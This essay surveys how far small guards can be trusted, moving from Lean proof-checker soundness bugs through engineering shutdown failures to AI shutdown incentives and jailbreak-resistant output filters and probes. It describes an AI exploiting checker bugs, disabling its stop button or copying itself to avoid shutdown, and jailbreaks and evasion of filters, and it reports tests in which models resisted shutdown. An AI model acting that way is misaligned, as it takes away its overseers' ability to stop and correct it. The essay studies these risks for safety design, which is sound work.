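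Verification does little to slow con-leche, which checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematical library, in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. But de Moura warns that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to developments the size of the Fermat proof, for which independent checks would be especially valuable.

People also have to run the checks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Lean's acceptance of AI-written code is strong evidence only after certain tests, and by mid-November nobody had systematically run them on these papers. People rushed to check a more famous result, an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with con-leche when it appeared in November, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con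 leche*.

### What small size achieved

The searches of 2026 show that even a few thousand lines of code written by experts can contain faults. They also show that an unsuccessful search proves little. The hash-collision fault was present in Lean 4.28.0, five releases before the August version, so it was probably already there when Claude found nothing in the official kernel in March. Anderson's panel had made the same point about teams that fail to break into a computer.

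Small size did help once someone had found a fault. Gopinathan could reduce a supposed disproof of a famous conjecture to a short example within three days, and the developers understood the fault well enough to repair it in an hour. Small size also made it practical to build alternative checkers. Breitner counts 36 Lean checkers in a public collection, and con-leche went from an early experiment at the end of July to a release with a proof in mid-October. Nobody could produce 36 versions of a large operating system, or prove one correct in eleven weeks. AI assistance explains part of that speed, but it would have helped much less with a program a thousand times larger.

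Quick repair may be enough for mathematics, because people can withdraw a false theorem. It helps less in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, where people run a powerful system as soon as the checker accepts its proof. The one-hour fix also depended on someone reporting the bug. An AI system trying to get a dangerous program past the checker would have no reason to report one.

Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. But developers may give models a reason to try by rewarding them in training whenever Lean accepts their proofs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas, on the consequences. Max expects that within a year an AI-written proof will pass Comparator with a hidden flaw that experts then fail to find for at least 48 hours. Thomas expects models to cheat but thinks experts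 will catch them sooner, because every attack must pass through a file of inert data that experts can examine in many ways. His argument is weakest for very long proofs, and he concedes that a small exploit inside a huge proof is a serious worry.

Lean stores its proofs, so people can recheck old ones whenever someone repairs a kernel. A team that uses a checker to approve AI-written programs should do this routinely. It should also avoid giving a newly approved program any power whose effects the team could not reverse if a later check failed.

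## Shutdown handlers

A team that finds it has approved a dangerous program needs a way to stop it. A shutdown handler seems the easiest kind of guard to trust, because it has only one thing to do. But stopping a machine takes four parts, and each works only if certain facts hold outside the handler. The ten-line program that cuts a server's power has all four:

| Part | In the ten-line program | What must be true |
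|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An operator creates the STOP file | Someone or something notices the danger |
| Signal path | The shared folder, the program and the network | Every link works at that moment, and the guarded system cannot break any of them |
| Actuator | The power strip | It can stop the machine from whatever condition the machine is in |
| Safe state | The server is off | The machine does no harm in this state, and nothing vital depends on it running |

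The handler also has to be fast enough. It prevents the harm only if detecting the danger, transmitting the shutdown order and stopping the machine together take less time than the harm takes to happen. Reading the handler's code may reveal part of the transmission time, but the detection and stopping times depend on the machine.

### The Therac-20's interlocks

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 were computer-controlled machines that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. They shared some software, including a fault that Leveson and Turner (1993) describe in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Operators often typed "x" for X-rays when they meant "e" for electrons, and then went back to correct it. If they did this during the eight seconds or so that the software took to set the machine's magnets, part of the software missed the correction, and the machine could end up with some parts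 set for X-rays and others for electrons.

This fault in the Therac-25 killed two patients at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The first was due to receive 180 rads but got an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, according to later simulations.

The Therac-25 shut itself off after about 0.3 seconds, which was too late. The screen then showed an underdose and a "treatment pause". The operator, who was used to harmless pauses, pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired at the patient again.

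On the Therac-20, the same fault only blew fuses. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his machine shut down as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the software fault. The Therac-20 had separate hardware circuits, called interlocks, that monitored the scanning of the electron beam and kept the beam from turning on if something was wrong. They responded to the actual state of the equipment, not to what the computer had recorded, and their signal did not pass through the faulty software. The safe state was also simple, because the beam could stay off while the patient waited for treatment.

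This is unusually good evidence for a simple guard, because two related machines had the same fault and only the one with independent interlocks was safe from it. According to Leveson's *Safeware*, the Therac-25's manufacturer, AECL, chose to rely on the computer instead of duplicating all the older hardware protections. Months before the Tyler deaths, AECL modified the machine after an earlier overdose and told users that its analysis showed an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude".

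The interlocks' one drawback was that they hid the fault. People at the Chicago centre had treated the blown fuses as a nuisance for as long as it had owned its Therac-20, and nobody traced them to the software until patients had died on the Therac-25. If a handler keeps having to act, something is wrong with the system it guards, and someone needs to investigate.

### Salem's stuck latches

The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had a simple shutdown handler that was designed to fail safely. Electric power holds a reactor's control rods above the core. When the power goes off, the rods drop in and stop the chain reaction. At Salem, this power passed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods. To open a breaker, the automatic protection system cut the current to an "undervoltage" coil, which released a latch. A power failure would also shut the reactor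 down.

On 22 February 1983, the water in Unit 1's steam generators fell too low and the protection system signaled a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. Operators had seen the water falling and shut the reactor down manually about three seconds later. The same thing happened on 25 February, but the manual shutdown came 25 seconds after the automatic signal. According to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, the manual signal also sent current to a second coil in each breaker, the "shunt" coil, which opened the breaker by a different mechanism.

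The trigger, the breakers and the rods all worked. The failure was in the last step of the signal path, where the undervoltage device had to turn an electrical signal into a movement. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) attributes the failure mainly to wear, accelerated by poor maintenance and a lack of lubrication. Nobody had done preventive maintenance on the breakers since their installation. In January, after a breaker failed on the plant's other reactor, workers cleaned and lubricated the devices on Unit 1, under work orders that classed the job as unrelated to safety. Both breakers worked on 20 February, but the undervoltage devices on both failed two days later.

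The staff did not notice the first failure until 26 February, when they re-examined a computer printout in response to questions from the NRC. The quick manual shutdown had concealed it, much as the Therac-20's interlocks concealed the software fault.

The shunt coil that shut down the reactor was not officially a safety device, and the plant's safety analysis did not rely on it. The NRC then required plants with Westinghouse reactors, such as Salem, and those with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to connect the automatic shutdown signal to the shunt coil as well. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, the agency also required all plants to test their different shutdown mechanisms independently. Independent testing matters because Salem's manual command operated both coils, so a successful manual shutdown could not show whether the undervoltage coil still worked.

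### How often both breakers fail

The NRC analysis of Salem includes estimates of how often such a system fails. One breaker fails to open on 0.15% of demands. If the two breakers failed independently, both would fail on 0.0015 × 0.0015 of demands, or about one in 440,000. But the NRC's model gives the second breaker a 19% chance of failing once the first has failed:

0.0015 × 0.19 = 0.000285, or one demand in 3,500

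Independent failures would account for less than 1% of that figure, so common causes account for the rest. Two breakers of the same design share the same weaknesses, and the same people neglect or mistreat them. A system with two breakers is about five times as reliable as a system with one, but it would be 667 times as reliable if the breakers failed independently.

The model also assumes that operators fail to shut the reactor down by hand one time in ten, which brings the overall figure to about one failure in 35,000 demands. These figures are estimates, and Salem's actual record was far worse. Across its two reactors, at least one breaker failed on four occasions in just over six months, including once during a test.

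A second protection system of a different kind can avoid many common-cause failures, which is why Britain's Sizewell B reactor has a simpler system behind its computerised one. Salem's shunt coil shows the benefit on a small scale, because it opened the breakers despite whatever had jammed their undervoltage latches.

### Chernobyl's shutdown button

At Chernobyl, the signal from the emergency button, AZ-5, reached the control rods and drove them down into the core, but the rods may have made matters worse. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an international group of safety advisers, describes their flaws.

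Each rod had a length of graphite below its neutron-absorbing part to keep water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, out of the channel while the rod was raised. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod began to move down, the graphite pushed this water out, so the chain reaction in the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part could slow it.

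On 26 April 1986, operators were running a test at low power with almost all the rods fully raised. The top and bottom halves of the core were reacting almost independently, so extra reactivity at the bottom was especially dangerous. After someone pressed the button, the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The IAEA advisers conclude that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor", though nobody knows for certain what started the surge. A drop in cooling water flow had probably already begun to raise the power.

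The rods were also slow, moving at 0.4 metres a second and taking 18 seconds to go all the way in. After the accident, Soviet experts argued to the IAEA that the large number of rods made up for their slowness, but a later Soviet commission called this view mistaken. Engineers have since installed a system that takes 2.5 seconds.

Engineers had discovered the graphite problem in 1983 while starting up two reactors, including the one that later exploded. The chief designer told other plants about it and proposed a limit on how many rods operators could raise completely, but nobody imposed the limit. Apparently many people believed the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

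A successful test of the button in ordinary conditions would therefore have been misleading. With enough rods partly inserted, the absorbing parts could take effect at once. The danger depended on where the rods were when someone pressed the button, and operators kept moving them to control the reactor's power. Giving a safety component a second job like this can leave it in the wrong position in an emergency. The Soviet investigators called the division between emergency and control rods "notional", since staff could convert one into the other at any time.

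### Cloudflare's kill switch

Cloudflare delivers and protects a large share of the world's web traffic. Its firewall applies thousands of rules to incoming requests, and engineers can use a kill switch to turn off a rule that causes problems. They had used the switch successfully several times. On 5 December 2025, it caused an outage of about 25 minutes that affected customers accounting for 28% of the company's web traffic, as Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day.

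Engineers were enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger buffer, so they decided to turn the tool off. This meant using the kill switch for the first time on an "execute" rule, which runs another set of rules.

The kill switch correctly skipped the rule. Because the rule was of the type "execute", three lines of code that collected the results then tried to store the results of running it. The place for storing them did not exist because the rule had not run. The program stopped with an error, and affected websites returned error pages.

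The actuator had therefore stopped the rule but left the rest of the program working as though the rule had run. The fault had been in the code for years, and a reader could have found it in those three lines, so it is a fair example of what careful inspection of a small component can prevent. Testing the switch on the old types of rule could not have revealed it. The company's newer system, written in Rust, did not have the error.

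The signal path made the damage worse by spreading the mistake so quickly. Cloudflare releases most changes gradually so that engineers can notice a problem before it spreads, but the kill switch used a separate system that reached every server within seconds, as an emergency control should. Cloudflare has since completed the changes it believes would have prevented this outage and a longer one in November 2025.

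Cloudflare planned to let traffic through without a security score when a configuration file is faulty, where the old code would have dropped the request. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours refusing access. But the safe state depends on which harm the guard is meant to prevent, and a company whose customers mainly fear being offline may reasonably let traffic through instead. Cloudflare expected to offer customers the choice for some services.

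### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its designers treated shutting down as safe for equipment that had to keep running. The rocket had two identical guidance units, one active and one in reserve, which measured its position and movement. A unit that detected any software exception was designed to report a failure, save a record and shut down its processor. The main computer would then switch to the other unit.

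The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces what happened about 37 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996:

1. Each unit was still running a function that aligned its sensors before launch and had no use in flight.
2. This function tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, for which the software had been written, and the number was too large.
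3. The reserve unit detected the error and shut down. The active unit did the same 72 milliseconds later.
4. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
5. The rocket turned sharply, began to break up and destroyed itself.

Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They believed these three could not get too large, but no one checked them against Ariane 5's flight path.

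The shutdown rule was a sensible response to random hardware faults. If a component in one unit broke, stopping that unit would prevent it from sending bad data, and the other could take over. But both units had the same software mistake, so the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working. The Board concluded that the decision to stop the processor was what "finally proved fatal". A unit could not restart in flight because it could no longer calculate which way the rocket was pointing.

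The Board's third recommendation was that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best available data, according to *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* from the European Space Agency (ESA). *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* says ESA also decided to remove the processor shutdown and turn off the alignment function after launch.

Stopping an AI agent that is answering questions is harmless, but stopping one halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave the records unusable. In the second case, the handler's designer needs either a safe state that the agent can reach from any point in its work or a second controller that can finish the job.

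### When the system can resist being stopped

None of these machines could anticipate a shutdown and act to prevent it. An AI agent might, because it chooses actions by their expected results, and being stopped changes those results. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists what a designer wants: people can safely turn the agent off, the agent neither blocks nor triggers the shutdown mechanism, and it otherwise does its job well.

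Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and none if someone stops it first. There is a 20% chance that its operators will press the stop button, and the agent can disable the button with almost no loss of points. Disabling it raises the agent's expected score from 8 points to almost 10, so an agent that simply maximises expected points will do so. The stop routine may therefore never run, even if it has been proved correct.

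The obvious remedy is to award the agent points for being stopped. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, examines this idea. The title is their word for an AI system's willingness to accept correction. Suppose the agent expects to earn 10 points by continuing. If the award is 15, it does best by getting itself stopped, perhaps by frightening its operators. If the award is 5, it does better by disabling the button. An award of exactly 10 makes it indifferent, and a designer could keep the award at the right level by calculating it from what the agent expects to earn by continuing.

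An agent that is indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed has no reason to maintain the button. If a wire comes loose and repairing it would lower the agent's score by a point, the agent will leave it loose. It also has no reason to include a stop routine in other programs it writes. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they studied met all their requirements.

Alexander Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that most possible goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because staying on leaves more outcomes open. For example, shutdown might lead to one outcome, while staying on can lead to any of three others. If each of the four is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, staying on is better in 75% of cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most possible goals reveals little about how a particular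 agent will behave. The objection is a good one, because developers do not choose an agent's goals at random, but it does not show that training produces goals that make an agent accept shutdown.

Researchers have reported some current models resisting shutdown in tests, but they disagree about how much this reveals about the models' behaviour elsewhere.

### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed making the agent uncertain about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to give the human what they want, but only the human knows how good the plan is for them.

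Let U be the plan's value to the human, and let switching off be worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, the plan goes ahead only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U or 0, whichever is larger in each case:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without the human. Waiting is never worse than that, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative.

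Suppose the plan is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad. If the robot assigns a 70% probability to the plan being good, acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If it waits for a human who never makes mistakes, it gets 10 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 7 on average. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e.

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Act at once | Wait, human never wrong | Wait, human wrong 10% of the time |
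|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The less confident robot should wait for a human who makes mistakes as long as e is below 30%, while the more confident one should wait only if e is below 1%. A robot that is too sure of what people want, and considers them irrational, has less reason to let them switch it off, a weakness that *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) points out.

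That is a serious limitation, because people most need an off switch when an AI system is confident and wrong. The game also assumes that the robot's only aim is to satisfy human preferences. If developers could reliably give a system that aim, they would already have solved much of the problem the switch is meant to address. The result is still useful because it shows that a capable agent need not resist shutdown and that training an agent to be overconfident can make it harder to stop.

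### Thornley's proposal

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to keep an agent from caring whether it is stopped, however confident it is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises Thornley's 2024 argument for why this is difficult. In the argument, an agent can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and do not depend on which options are available. Under these assumptions, the agent will prevent the shutdown if it expects to achieve more by staying on, and cause it if it expects to achieve more by being off.

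Thornley's solution is to train agents that have no preference between outcomes in which they run for different lengths of time. They still prefer better results to worse ones when the running time is the same. Adding a small reward to one side tips the exact balance that Soares and colleagues studied, but it does not give Thornley's agent a preference between a short run and a long one.

Suppose an agent collects 3 coins if someone stops it early and 10 if it runs to the end, and each has a 50% chance. For one coin, it can interfere with the button and reduce the chance of an early stop to 10%:

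| | Stopped early | Runs to the end | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leaves the button alone | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Pays to interfere | 2 | 9 | 8.3 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and pays to interfere with the button. Thornley's agent compares only outcomes of the same length, 3 coins against 2 and 10 against 9. Interfering gets it fewer coins in both cases, so it leaves the button alone. It still has a reason to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time it has.

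The argument depends on the agent losing something when it interferes. If the agent could disable the button without losing anything, the two rows would be equal within each column and the agent would have no reason to refrain. The loss of a coin in the example may be a realistic assumption, because interfering usually takes time or effort that the agent could use for its task. But an agent might also damage a shutdown mechanism by accident, and these preferences give it little reason to take care.

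Researchers have trained agents to choose in roughly this way in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares. This shows that the training can work in a small setting, where people can list every outcome and measure how long each run lasts. It is weak evidence that the training would work on an LLM agent with thousands of possible actions, which might learn the pattern in training and abandon it in an unfamiliar situation. "Running time" also becomes unclear if the agent can start a copy of itself on another computer before someone stops the original.

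So even if the training succeeds, operators still need a trigger, signal path and actuator that the agent cannot reach. They should regularly stop the system while it is doing real work, in awkward states as well as ordinary ones, and test each way of stopping it separately.

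## Output filters

Stopping a whole system is a drastic way to prevent one bad answer. An output filter lets the guarded system carry on, but it has to reach a verdict on every output. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a filter for Anthropic's Claude models that works in four stages:

1. Representation: the filter receives the answer as tokens, which are words or parts of words, while the model is still writing.
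2. Test: after each token, it calculates a score for how likely the complete answer is to be harmful.
3. Verdict: it compares the score with a threshold that the developers chose.
4. Action: if the score is above the threshold, the system stops the answer there.

Any of these can fail while the others work. When Anthropic invited people to attack an early version, the filter flagged the harmful text in one person's attack, but a mistake in the surrounding code released up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words. The attack therefore seemed to have defeated the system completely. As at Salem, the order to stop was correct, but the last step did not carry it out.

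An output filter does not have to trigger a refusal. When a filter on Claude Fable 5 fires, Anthropic passes the request to a less capable model, which can still help an ordinary user but is less useful to a malicious one.

### Rules and judgements

A filter that blocks every answer containing the word "poison" takes one line of code, and its specification is just as short. But whether an answer contains that word matters little in itself. The filter would block advice on treating a poisoned child, and it would let through a dangerous recipe that didn't use the word.

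An output filter is meant to catch answers that would help someone do harm. Nobody has a precise definition of such answers, so developers train a model on examples. "Constitutional Classifiers" (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a filter based on a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of permitted and restricted topics. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. An LLM writes harmless and harmful examples for each topic, and the developers add translated and reworded versions. They then train a second LLM, the filter, to tell the two groups apart. The constitution is too vague to serve as a specification, so nobody can prove that the filter follows it.

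The designer therefore has to choose between a rule simple enough to verify, which usually checks for the wrong thing, and a filter that checks for the right thing but is itself a large model that nobody can verify.

Bhattarai and Vu want a deterministic checker to approve an agent's actions. They argue that learned filters can never provide a guarantee, because an attacker can write the text on which the filter's verdict is based. Their proof is only a sketch, and its conclusion is that the chance of a wrong verdict is above zero. That would be true even of a filter that failed once in a billion attacks, so it is more useful to ask how often real filters fail.

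### What a guard can enforce by watching

Guards that can only observe a system and halt it cannot enforce some kinds of rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed guards that observe a system step by step and halt it before a forbidden step, as security kernels and firewalls do. Such a guard, which he calls an execution monitor, can use information about what the system has done and is about to do, but not about what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

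Schneider proved that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose violation always shows in a finite stretch of behaviour, after which nothing can put it right. Let Γ be the set of acceptable runs of a system. Γ is a safety property if:

Every run outside Γ begins with a finite sequence of steps that no run in Γ begins with.

Three rules show the difference:

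- "Never open a file without permission" is a safety property, because the violation is complete as soon as the file opens.
- "Every user eventually gets a turn at the printer" is not. However long someone has waited, the turn could still come.
- "Reveal nothing about the secret number" is not a safety property either. If a program sends a 7, whether this reveals anything depends on whether it would also have sent a 7 if the secret had been different. The monitor sees only one run.

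Some safety properties are also unenforceable. For example, a monitor cannot ensure that nobody waits more than ten seconds, because time keeps passing after it halts the program.

Schneider's main example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. Suppose the ban concerns one secret file. The monitor needs a single bit of memory, which changes from 0 to 1 when the program reads the file:

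| Next step | Bit before | Verdict | Bit after |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Send a greeting | 0 | Allow | 0 |
| Read the secret file | 0 | Allow | 1 |
| Add up some figures | 1 | Allow | 1 |
| Send the total | 1 | Halt | – |

The bit has two values and there are three kinds of step (reading the file, sending and anything else), so a person can check all six cases by hand. The monitor cannot determine whether the total reveals anything about the secret, so it enforces a stricter rule than people want and blocks some harmless messages.

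The main difficulty is identifying everything that counts as a "send". Schneider warns that a program may have many ways of sending, some buried deep inside it, and the designer has to find them all. A designer might easily miss the file lock, for example, through which a Trojan horse could leak a letter.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule "produce nothing that helps anyone build a weapon", although the rule resembles enforceable ones in that nobody can take back an instruction once someone has read it. The monitor would need a test that recognises a helpful passage, and nobody can write one. Whether a passage helps also depends on what the reader already knows, which the output does not show. Giving the monitor more memory would not solve either problem.

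Anthropic's filter uses a score as a substitute for harm and stops any answer at the first token whose score is above the threshold. This rule is a safety property, and enforcing it takes only one comparison per token. The only uncertainty is how well the score tracks harm.

### Monitors with little memory

A one-bit monitor is easy to check, but many rules need more memory. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) examines monitors that remember which events have happened but not in what order. Tracking 20 possible events takes 20 bits, which gives the memory about a million possible states. Any of the 20 events may come next, so there are about 21 million cases, and a tester running a million tests a second could try them all in about 21 seconds.

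Fong proved that monitors that don't record the order of events can enforce strictly fewer rules than monitors with a full record. Suppose a rule allows only the sequences abcd and badc, along with their beginnings. Once a and b have happened, the monitor's memory is the same whichever came first. It must then allow c next to permit abcd and d next to permit badc, so it also accepts abdc, which the rule forbids.

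Many useful rules depend only on which events have happened, not on their order. One, called the Chinese Wall, prevents a consultant who has seen one bank's files from opening a competitor's. Another prevents a program that has connected to the network from reading the user's files. To enforce the ban on sending after reading a secret file, a monitor likewise needs to record only whether the program has read the file. A monitor with no memory could enforce that ban only by forbidding the program ever to send, or ever to read the file.

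Fong cautions that the result depends on how designers describe events. If every event carries its position, as in "send, step 41", then the set of past events also gives their order, and the limited monitor can enforce everything that a full one can. But its memory then grows with every step, so the design is no longer simple.

A monitor can also enforce more rules if it can do more than halt the system. Fong cites research showing that monitors able to insert or hold back actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, a monitor that can only halt a shop's software cannot guarantee that customers who pay receive their goods, because the software might stop after taking the money. It could guarantee this if it were able to hold back each payment until the goods had gone out. Similarly, an output filter that holds back the whole answer can judge it as a whole,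 but the user has to wait.

### When no fast filter can work

These results assume that a monitor can recognise a forbidden event. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no efficient filter can do so.

Their proofs rely on time-lock puzzles, which take a long, predictable time to solve no matter how many computers work on them. In a standard puzzle, the solver must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the best known method is to start with r, then square the current number and take the remainder t times in a row. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to find the answer faster.

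With n = 5 × 7 = 35, r = 3 and t = 10, squaring r ten times modulo n gives 11. The shortcut divides the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24, which leaves a remainder of 16. It then computes 3^16 modulo n, which is also 11, with only four squarings. In a realistic puzzle, the slow method might need a billion squarings and the shortcut a few thousand multiplications.

The main theorem is about filters on prompts. If time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts such that any filter much faster than the model fails to tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The filter fails because it doesn't have time to solve a puzzle that the model can solve.

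Another theorem covers output filters, including those that run longer than the model. For any model, there is a second model whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's, and detecting the harm would take an enormous calculation.

Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist, though cryptographers have good reasons to believe they do. Quantum computers could break the squaring puzzle, but newer versions are based on a different problem that may resist quantum attacks.

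Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make AI safe, but their theorems show only that some models defeat such filters, not that ordinary models do. They acknowledge that the model in their main proof may be contrived. Their theorem on outputs also applies better to harms that are hard to foresee, such as those of a complicated business plan, than to instructions that a person must be able to read and follow.

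The theorem on prompts also does not apply if there are few possible prompts. One choice from a menu of 20 commands carries about four bits, too little to contain a puzzle, so a narrow interface is a real defence. The theorems also do not rule out filters that can examine the inside of the model.

The results still expose a weakness in the case for small guards. A filter is appealing partly because it needs much less computing power than the system it guards, but the main proof relies on that same difference. To rule out a model of this kind, developers would have to verify something about the guarded system, which the guard was supposed to make unnecessary.

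### How well learned filters work

About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the early version of Anthropic's filter in search of a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model past its safeguards on nearly every question in a field. None of them got the model to answer all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the filter also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable as a product.

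Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version to block information about chemical weapons. Although nobody can verify this component, it reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%, and its training had not included attacks of those kinds. It also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

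The filter's size was part of the reason. When the team trained filters of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms, so shrinking a filter like this to make it simpler also makes it less effective.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. The first has separate filters for prompts and answers. The second has one filter that reads each answer together with its prompt, since the same sentence can be harmless in reply to one question and dangerous in reply to another. In the third, a small model screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one. In the fourth, a linear probe does the screening by testing the guarded model's internal state, which takes very little compute. A "serious failure" here is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five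 of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Serious failures found | Attack attempts | Share of real queries refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for prompt and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small model, then larger filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Linear probe, then larger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

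The reduction in compute is large and well supported. The evidence that the third system is also the hardest to defeat is weaker. If it failed as often as the first, 198,000 independent attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it failed as often as the second, there would be one or none almost half the time. The tests also differed in the models guarded, some of the questions, and the payments to attackers. Experts outside the official programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

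The 0.05% refusal rate, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those refusals were presumably justified, so the rate of wrongful refusals was lower.

Stronger models may call for more caution. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately strict filters, which triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure is not directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and Fable's filters cover more subjects, including hacking. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a filter, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

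If the filter had been a word list, an engineer could have found the rule that caused that mistake and deleted it. Developers can retrain a learned filter or move its threshold, but either change may affect how it classifies other questions. Anthropic reports fewer wrongful blocks with the later Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5 at launch, and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1.

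### Is a linear probe simple?

As an LLM processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies every activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the activations, and training on harmless and harmful examples sets the weights w and the constant b. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how much computation a probe needs with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. By their figures, the model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so the probe takes in 188,416 numbers per token and needs about 377,000 operations. A small separate language model would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

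Anthropic's system averages the probe's score over successive tokens so that a single odd token does not trigger the probe. If the average is high, the larger filter examines the exchange, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic. The final score combines the outputs of both. Because the probe alone does not cause a refusal, the developers can make it oversensitive.

Google's experience shows what the simplest kind of probe can miss. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They examined prompts, not answers, but the same trade appears:

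| Test | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | False alarms on harmless security questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, average score | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 11% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11% | 2% | 14% | 17% |
| Chosen probe | 9% | 3% | 1% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full LLM | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 14% |

The simplest probe, in the first row, was trained only on short prompts and missed almost every attack in very long ones. Taking the highest moving average fixed that but caused many more false alarms. The chosen probe is no longer linear, because it passes the activations through a small neural network and then weighs the tokens in ten different ways. Across all the tests, it performed nearly as well as the full LLM and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

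Kramár and colleagues got an even lower error rate by having the LLM decide the cases, about 8%, in which the probe's result was uncertain, although the margins of error were wide. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. But the chosen probe missed 42% of a set of attacks that another AI model had rewritten, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

A linear probe is clearly simple in only the first of the four senses, which is that it has little code. Specialists could prove that the code adds up the numbers correctly, but not that a high total means danger. The probe's interface is very wide, and when Cunningham and colleagues narrowed it by letting their probe read fewer layers, more attacks succeeded.

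The probe also depends heavily on the LLM it guards, because the LLM produces all of its input. The Therac-20's interlocks, by contrast, had their own circuits for monitoring the beam. A probe works only as long as the LLM represents harmful material much as it did when the probe was trained, so the whole LLM belongs to the probe's trusted computing base.

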